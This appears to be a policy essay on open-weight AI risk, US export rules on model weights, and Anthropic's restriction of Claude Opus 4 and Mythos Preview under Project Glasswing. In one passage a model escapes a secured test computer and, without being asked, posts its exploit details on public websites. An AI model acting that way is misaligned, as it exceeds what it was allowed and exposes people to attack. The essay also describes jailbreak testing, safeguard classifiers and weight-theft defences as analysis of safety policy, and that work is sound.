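| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences can absorb the addition | Models also help defenders test code and explain malicious programs |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. As part of their fourth step, they compared open models with closed ones, which a provider can monitor. They doubted that monitoring would help much here, because a security engineer and a criminal may send the same request.

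The fourth and sixth steps are the weak points. The absence of known cases is weak evidence because nobody can monitor how people use downloaded weights, a problem OpenAI had already met with GPT-2. The answer also depends on defenders having better tools than attackers. If a developer published a model stronger than anything defenders were using, attackers would get it the same day, and defenders who had not yet run it would be behind. A 2024 conclusion about that year's models is very weak evidence about today's, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

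By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable in their other worked example, fake sexual images of real people. People had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and fine-tuning let non-experts target a specific person. They still didn't recommend restricting the general models, because these already ran on laptops and phones and nobody could recall them. They favoured acting against the distribution of the images and of models tailored for this abuse. A high marginal risk therefore justifies restricting weights only if the restriction comes early enough to work.

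Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They meant that none of the six, taken alone, could show that open models increased the risk, and they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. They also acknowledged that the test does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot determine by itself whether a model should be released, and that it cannot cover dangers no one has thought of.

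### How small steps add up

The GPT-2 and gpt-oss decisions both relied partly on comparisons with recent models. Such comparisons allow a large increase in risk to build up in small steps. If regulators ignored any release that raised the risk by less than 10% over the best model already public, ten successive releases that each raised it by 9% would all pass, and the risk would end up at about 2.4 times its original level.

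The fault lies in the choice of baseline. In Kapoor and colleagues' second and third steps, the analyst describes the risks and defences that would exist without any open models, so the baseline doesn't rise when someone publishes a stronger one. Developers who compare their model with the latest open rival are answering an easier question, which is how much risk their model adds to that from models already public. That question matters for a single developer, whose restraint achieves little if an equal model is already public. But a government can set rules for many publishers at once, so it should consider the total risk that open models add. NTIA's thresholds would have measured this if officials had fixed them in advance as levels of danger, but the recommendations left officials to choose the numbers later.

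A comparison on release day also misses later changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model can still be jailbroken. They suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for further evaluation. With open weights, developers can use such a trigger to warn defenders and plan the next release, but they cannot recall weights they have already released.

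### Who has to prove what

NTIA placed the burden of proof on those who want to restrict open weights. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence first can delay action. That risk applies here because the government had to prove its case before a capability reached an open model, and by NTIA's account it lacked the means to gather that proof. Officials' failure to produce evidence may therefore reflect their budget more than the level of danger.

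AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary from August 2025, makes the opposing case that precaution falls hardest on open models. A company that keeps its weights private can comply with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules because it controls who uses the model and how. Publishing the weights gives up that control, and the company may face liability for what strangers do. Many laws exempt cheap or small models, but an open developer whose frontier model crosses the threshold has no clear way to comply. According to the commentary, the result would be an economy that rents its most important technology from a few firms. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

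The commentary would therefore permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Its standard considers confidence in the risk estimate as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. Most of the catastrophic scenarios do not meet that standard. The commentary cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found that the real-world effect of AI on biological attacks was still unclear.

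Supporters of precaution have a good answer to the charge of unequal treatment, which is that a developer that cannot correct its mistakes has reason to check more carefully beforehand. The commentary concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. Its comparison with electricity, which it says nobody would restrict without compelling evidence, weakens its argument here because a power company can disconnect a customer.

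The confidence requirement has a more serious flaw. A developer that runs no tests produces no confident evidence of danger, so it would be free to publish. The commentary's proposals would largely fix this by requiring frontier developers, if necessary, to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes, and document their reasons for publishing. Defenders of openness can then reply to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell that compulsory testing produces evidence without banning anything, while bans tend to outlast the uncertainty that justified them.

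Some of the commentary's facts are now out of date, including its 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes attackers taking login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. That case involved a hosted model, so it does not show what open weights add, but it weakens the claim that the underlying danger is speculative.

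There is still disagreement about whether to publish a model's weights when safety tests are inconclusive. The commentary's approach would allow publication, while a precautionary regulator would wait. Waiting is easier to defend when the delay is short and further tests are likely to be informative than when it has no end date. A reasonable division would make the developer responsible for providing evidence before publication, since it has the model, staff and computers, and make the government responsible for justifying any lasting ban. NTIA came close to proposing the developer's part of this division when it suggested testing certain models before their weights became widely available.

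### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security treated weights as goods that a hostile state might acquire. Its rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips and set quotas on them for many countries. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covers items that may need an export licence. The entry applied to the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more.

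The bureau chose training compute, the total number of operations used in training, as a stand-in for capability. Models with the same architecture generally perform better with more compute. Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so a company could know in advance whether its model would need a licence. The rule uses the usual estimate of about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

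The rule also had a provision that bears on distillation, though the bureau didn't use the word. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data to its model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training that model too. A small model trained largely on the unpublished output of a large closed model would therefore count as large itself. A developer could avoid the provision by using such data in no more than a tenth of the training operations, and a modest amount of well-chosen data can transfer a good deal of skill.

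NTIA had already warned against relying on numbers like these. Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. NTIA gave an example based on model size, in which Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA considered compute useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but the bureau used it to decide who needed a licence, though it promised to consider better measures as they became available.

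The bureau said it put the line at 10<sup>26</sup> because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Officials expected the next generation of models, above that line, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The restriction therefore rested on a forecast about models at a scale that no open model was then known to have reached.

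### Who could receive the weights

In principle, every export of controlled weights needed a licence, whatever the destination. Exceptions and review policies then largely determined who could receive them, mainly according to where the recipient had its headquarters. The bureau's list of favoured places comprised the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe.

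| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A company from a listed place, storing the weights in a listed place | No licence needed, under an exception |
| A company from a listed place, storing them elsewhere | No licence needed if the facility met the security conditions; exception unavailable in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| A company from anywhere else | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
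| A foreign customer using the model over the internet | No new restriction |

The controls also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. A separate exemption let companies from listed places give foreign nationals on their permanent staff access to the weights. US law would otherwise treat that access as a "deemed export" to the employees' home countries.

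AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the operative text, sets out the security conditions for storing weights outside the listed places. The building needed guards on patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and the server rooms could not have windows. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the site met a demanding federal security standard. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, run a programme against insider threats, and reject applicants who had worked for the government or military of an embargoed country.

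To limit theft over the network, one condition required operators to cap each connection at the data rate it legitimately needed. If a thief could still copy the full weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface on it. Copying a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second. A few hundred people chatting with a model at once receive roughly that much text, so this restriction would have applied to any busy service. The condition is a sensible safeguard against copying the weights, but it does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

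### Why published weights were exempt

US export law has long excluded published technology and software, and the bureau applied that exclusion to model weights. An American developer would have needed a licence to send its best model to a bank in Singapore, and the bureau would probably have refused. But the developer could have published the same weights online for anyone to download without a licence.

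The bureau had reasons beyond legal custom for this exclusion. It judged that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones and that for now their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks. It mentioned small research groups studying safety and small firms that had built leading translation tools on open weights. It cited NTIA's report and repeated the promise to keep watching. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 export order, traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information, which suggests that removing it would have invited a constitutional challenge.

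The exemption also covered closed models built on open ones. A company could take published weights, train them further and keep the result secret without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed under 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of the current threshold if that was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the control list entry gives it as 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is a quarter of 10<sup>26</sup>.

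The threshold could rise as open models improved. The entry did not control a closed model if its training took less compute than developers would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a set of common benchmarks. If someone published an open model that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, the entry would no longer control closed models trained with less. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. It wanted exporters to have certainty, so better training methods could not lower the threshold again.

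The 2025 rule's comparison of closed models with open ones put the marginal-risk test into export law. Small increases in risk can each pass that test and add up to a large one, and the rule had the same weakness. Each stronger open release, from any country, including China, would have lifted controls on another group of closed models. The comparison also used general benchmarks, so an open model that excelled at mathematics and coding but knew little about pathogens could have lifted controls on closed models that knew far more about them.

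### The rescission in May 2025

The bureau announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule's requirements. Some commentary gives the wrong date for the rescission. The new administration said in the announcement, as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay, that the rule had "stifled American innovation". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and said it would formalise the rescission later and issue a replacement.

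That reason concerns the rule's burden, not whether stolen weights could be dangerous. It also fits the chip quotas better than the controls on weights, which applied only to the largest closed models and left foreign customers free to use those models over the internet. But both were part of the same rule, so they were dropped together. No exporter ever had to meet the licence test or the security conditions, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. When the Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no entry for model weights on its control list and used other powers.

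### Two ideas of the danger

NTIA considered what anyone, from foreign states to amateurs, might do with a model, and asked how much openness added to abilities they already had. The bureau focused on particular recipients, such as foreign militaries, intelligence services and terrorist groups, and on how bad a single loss of weights would be. It argued that a terrorist organisation with one copy of an advanced model's weights could use all the model's capabilities permanently, and that this justified a presumption of denial.

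Taken alone, that argument applies even more strongly to publication, which makes the weights available to every terrorist organisation at once. Yet the same department restricted exports on the basis of a forecast and demanded substantial evidence before restricting publication. The difference is defensible because ordinary users lose much more when publication is restricted. They can still use a closed model online while its weights are kept in secure buildings, but keeping open weights off the internet takes away what makes them valuable, such as private use, modification and independent study.

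The defence also depends on open models remaining well behind closed ones, as both agencies assumed they would for the time being. If an American company had published the weights of the world's most capable model while the rule was in force, it would have needed no licence, and the threshold would have risen to exempt its competitors' weights as well. The government could have stopped the release only under the conditions NTIA had set out, which were evidence that the risks substantially outweighed the benefits and a legal power to intervene. NTIA thought that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide that power, but it did not examine the question in detail.

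## Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview without any law requiring it to. In May 2025, the month the US government dropped its export rule, the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards and stronger protection of the weights because it could not rule out that the model would help an amateur build a biological weapon. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software, and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems.

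### How company policies use thresholds

AI developers began publishing rules for such cases in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of the resulting policies. Nine set capability thresholds, eleven include protection of the weights, and all twelve include safeguards on use. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

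To set a threshold, a company starts with a harm, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks or runaway automation of AI research. It works out how a model could contribute to that harm and how capable the model would have to be for the contribution to be serious. It then tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company needs stronger safeguards against misuse by customers and stronger security against theft of the weights.

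Some of these thresholds use baselines that don't change when a competitor releases a new model, so they avoid the drift that affected OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models. OpenAI's policy measures a model's help to a would-be weapon maker against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measures it against a world without generative AI.

The policies are less precise about how much help counts than about the baselines. They refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help, and companies decide what that means. Anthropic has since conceded that its higher biological threshold, read literally, already covers many models because they make expert teams generally more productive. It said it would probably rewrite the threshold to require help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, as it had intended.

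### Why Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2, the baseline, relied on trained refusals and on defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

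Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold but had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more worrying. Some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved much less, and Anthropic did not think it approached the threshold.

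None of this proved that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and Anthropic said it was still deciding whether it had. But Anthropic's policy called for the higher protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. NTIA had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict open weights, whereas Anthropic took on the burden of showing that a model was safe enough for the lower standard. Anthropic could accept that burden because unnecessary protections on a hosted model use some computing power and wrongly block some requests, and the company can remove them later.

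### The safeguards on use

Anthropic assumed that making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would need repeated help. It therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work reliably across many dangerous questions. It did not try to stop the model from giving out single, widely available facts, such as the formula for sarin.

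The main safeguard was a pair of filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff wrote down which uses were prohibited, which were legitimate but close to dangerous work, and which were plainly harmless. A language model generated example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trained the filters on these examples to check requests and answers in real time. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring programs looked for what the filters had missed, and outside hackers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic could generate many variations of a newly found jailbreak and retrain the filters on them within days or weeks.

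These hackers and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had fixed. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking, an early form of the access that Anthropic later gave to security teams.

This standard is very hard to meet with open weights. Anthropic acknowledged in a note to its policy that testing might be difficult or impossible to pass if it released the weights, since fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards. The rule never explicitly banned open release, but it came close to doing so for a model at this level.

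### Protecting the weights from theft

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, an employee needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company laptops ran only approved software. By then 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks.

The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need nearly twelve days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company time to notice. The US export rule had included a similar condition for foreign data centres. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

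The security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
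| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

ASL-3 is close to level 3. It covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by employees who have that access or can request it.

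Anthropic left out the most capable states on the grounds that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a state with its own laboratories has little use for help meant for beginners. It is much less plausible for a model that finds unknown flaws in software, because a state's hackers look for such flaws. Even in the biological case, a state that stole the weights could fail to keep them secret.

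### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7 with the announcement of Mythos Preview, describes how the company reached its decision. Early in training, the model looked likely to be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on February 24. After staff found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, Anthropic concluded that defenders should have it first.

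Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low, including from biological weapons. In that area, it found the model strong at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new ideas would work. In a trial that asked participants to plan a catastrophic biological attack, none produced a plan without critical flaws, with or without the model running on its own.

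This case shows that a threshold policy can allow a company to release a model it considers too dangerous to sell, if the danger doesn't quite match those the policy describes. Anthropic used its own judgement to restrict the model. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have released it without breaking a similar policy.

The cyber tests supported the decision, though some had become too easy to be very informative. Mythos Preview attempted 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, ten times each and succeeded every time. In CyberGym, a more informative test, a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a rough description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 across 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

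In another test, the model had to turn one of the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into an exploit, an attack that runs the attacker's own code. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use one. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such an attack, so the result does not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

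Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a simulated corporate network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours to break through. It was the first model to finish. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study the year before, every model had scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small company networks with weak defences from start to finish. But no one was defending the test network, and the model failed on a second network that imitated industrial control systems. It also found no new way out of a well-configured, fully updated sandbox.

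A model withheld from customers can still endanger the company that uses it. During a test, a researcher told an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. It had no access to its own weights.

### Who received it, and on what terms

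Anthropic named the defensive programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

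Partners used the model through hosted services and never received the weights. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's monitoring programs checked for prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and for work that could help attackers or defenders, such as developing exploits. The programs recorded these exchanges but didn't block them, because a defender often needs to build an exploit to confirm that a flaw matters.

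On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

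OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, instead restricted certain abilities of its models and left the models on general sale. OpenAI verifies users' identities and refuses fewer requests from approved defenders, but still blocks requests that could lead to real harm. It also trained special versions of its models for this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that one of them refuses fewer legitimate security requests, and that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Glasswing, by comparison, began with around 50 organisations.

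Anthropic later moved towards the same design. In October 2026, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the least restricted one. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the tiers. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model, on 50 attack tasks illustrates how much the tiers differ.

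| Access | Intended work | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | General use | 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of safety systems, by a few organisations | Not reported |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. At that tier, protection depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring users. A criminal who steals an approved team's login can use the model's full capabilities, at least until Anthropic notices.

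### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By May 22, six weeks after the launch, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high- or critical-severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A later survey of some of the partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic thought the true total was probably several times larger, but does not report how many the partners had fixed.

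The record is better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in such software. The November figures below come from that page. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that relayed them to a security mailing list.

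| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled. People had to check each finding, write it up and design a repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through that process. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without an independent check.

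Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has repeatedly audited the programme. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, against 629 on its summary page. He also found about 1,650 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity and not yet judged the rest.

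Claude also overrated the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers, who are responsible for the code, still considered about half of these flaws serious.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he traced to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders repaired flaws before criminals learned of them, which was the aim. His count leaves out the thousands of flaws Anthropic has not made public.

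### Whether defenders used the delay

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named this strategy in 2025. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who fear that AI will help terrorists and who want to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. She considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of the adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner* describes this buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability, when society can build resistance to misuse.

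*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly called for more work on adaptation to complement controls on the models themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* objects to relying on nonproliferation because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The essay also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions.

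A buffer helps only to the extent that people use it to patch software; otherwise, attackers can exploit the same weaknesses a year later. Project Glasswing is the first large test of this, and its results depend heavily on who owns the code.

Companies that could repair their own products did so quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. These companies had Mythos Preview, the code and paid engineers, so the delay helped them and their users.

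Open-source projects did much worse. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched about 23 of the reported flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 149. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if the reports stopped. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic misses some patches. But in June the company expected many rivals to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. To clear the backlog in that time, maintainers would have to patch flaws several times faster, and users would still have to install the patches to be protected.

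Anthropic's spending was poorly matched to this problem, because it offered up to 25 times as much in model use as it donated to open-source groups. Some of that model use can help, since partners can write patches with the model as well as find flaws. But volunteers who have asked for fewer reports mainly need paid help with reviewing and testing. Anthropic has recognised this, and said in June that it would shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the repairs installed.

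### Objections to the programme

Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks, software firms and countries would get a head start, and its first list was mostly very large American companies. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, objected that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", as Quartz (2026) reported in May. Anthropic relaxed the rule within weeks, letting partners share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. A second Quartz report (2026) describes large banks passing findings on to smaller ones.

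Anthropic defends the selection by arguing that a repair to a common operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it, including people whose employers were never invited. That is true of shared software, but such repairs don't fix a hospital's badly configured machines. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and in June it had admitted about 200. It suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. That body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals, which nobody could require Anthropic to do.

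Critics had called GPT-2's staged release a publicity stunt, and Mythos Preview drew the same suspicion. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. Withholding such details is normal while flaws remain unpatched, because publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of unreleased findings, which let outsiders confirm later that it had not altered them.

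Schneier is partly right about the comparison with other models. Anthropic acknowledged that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos Preview had a bigger lead in finding the subtlest ones and in turning flaws into attacks. The evidence for this claim is stronger than it was for GPT-2, because some of it comes from outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The restriction surely helped Anthropic's reputation, but that does not mean the danger is imaginary.

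Anthropic's urgency depended on its premise that rivals would catch up. By November, the ability to carry out complex cyberattacks had already spread within the company's product line. On one test of this ability, reported for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, though on a different set of tasks. Mythos 5.2 cost about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview had. Models with these abilities were no longer rare by then, so safeguards and vetting were the main barriers to public access. Open-weight developers are catching up too.

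### Fable 5 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had always meant to sell models of this class once it could block their most dangerous uses. On June 2 it wrote that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, and gave vetted partners access to Mythos 5. The US government soon issued an export order that suspended access to both models.

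The two lines have continued as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model but have different rules. Only organisations vetted for security or life-science work can use Mythos 5.2. The safeguards lowered performance only slightly on a test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These scores don't measure how well the safeguards hold against a determined attacker. Neither does the October test, in which Anthropic's filters stopped all 50 attack tasks at the first prompt, because a real attacker would rephrase and try again.

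Between restricting Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened its policy's commitment to pause. The 2025 version had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. In December 2025, METR still listed Anthropic among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic adopted a third version, which no longer commits it to pause on its own when a model crosses a threshold. The company must still report whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it now publishes regular assessments of the overall risk from its models.

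There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer that pauses alone gives up its influence while less careful rivals continue, and the world may be no safer. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it alarming that the industry was heading for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across all companies. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is also when its judgement of its own risk is least reliable. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, had already noted that these policies are voluntary in the United States. The pause commitment played no part in either restriction, since Anthropic chose to protect Opus 4 and to withhold Mythos Preview. It would have mattered if the company had wanted to go ahead with a model that its own policy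 required it to stop.

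## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals unless it had a licence, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Developers had restricted their own models in the earlier cases, but here the government imposed the restriction, applying export law to models that ran on their provider's computers. Neither the government nor Anthropic cited an attack carried out with either model.

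### Eighteen days under export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, which went only to Project Glasswing partners. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

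| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time; Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
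| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In the June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. The company had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

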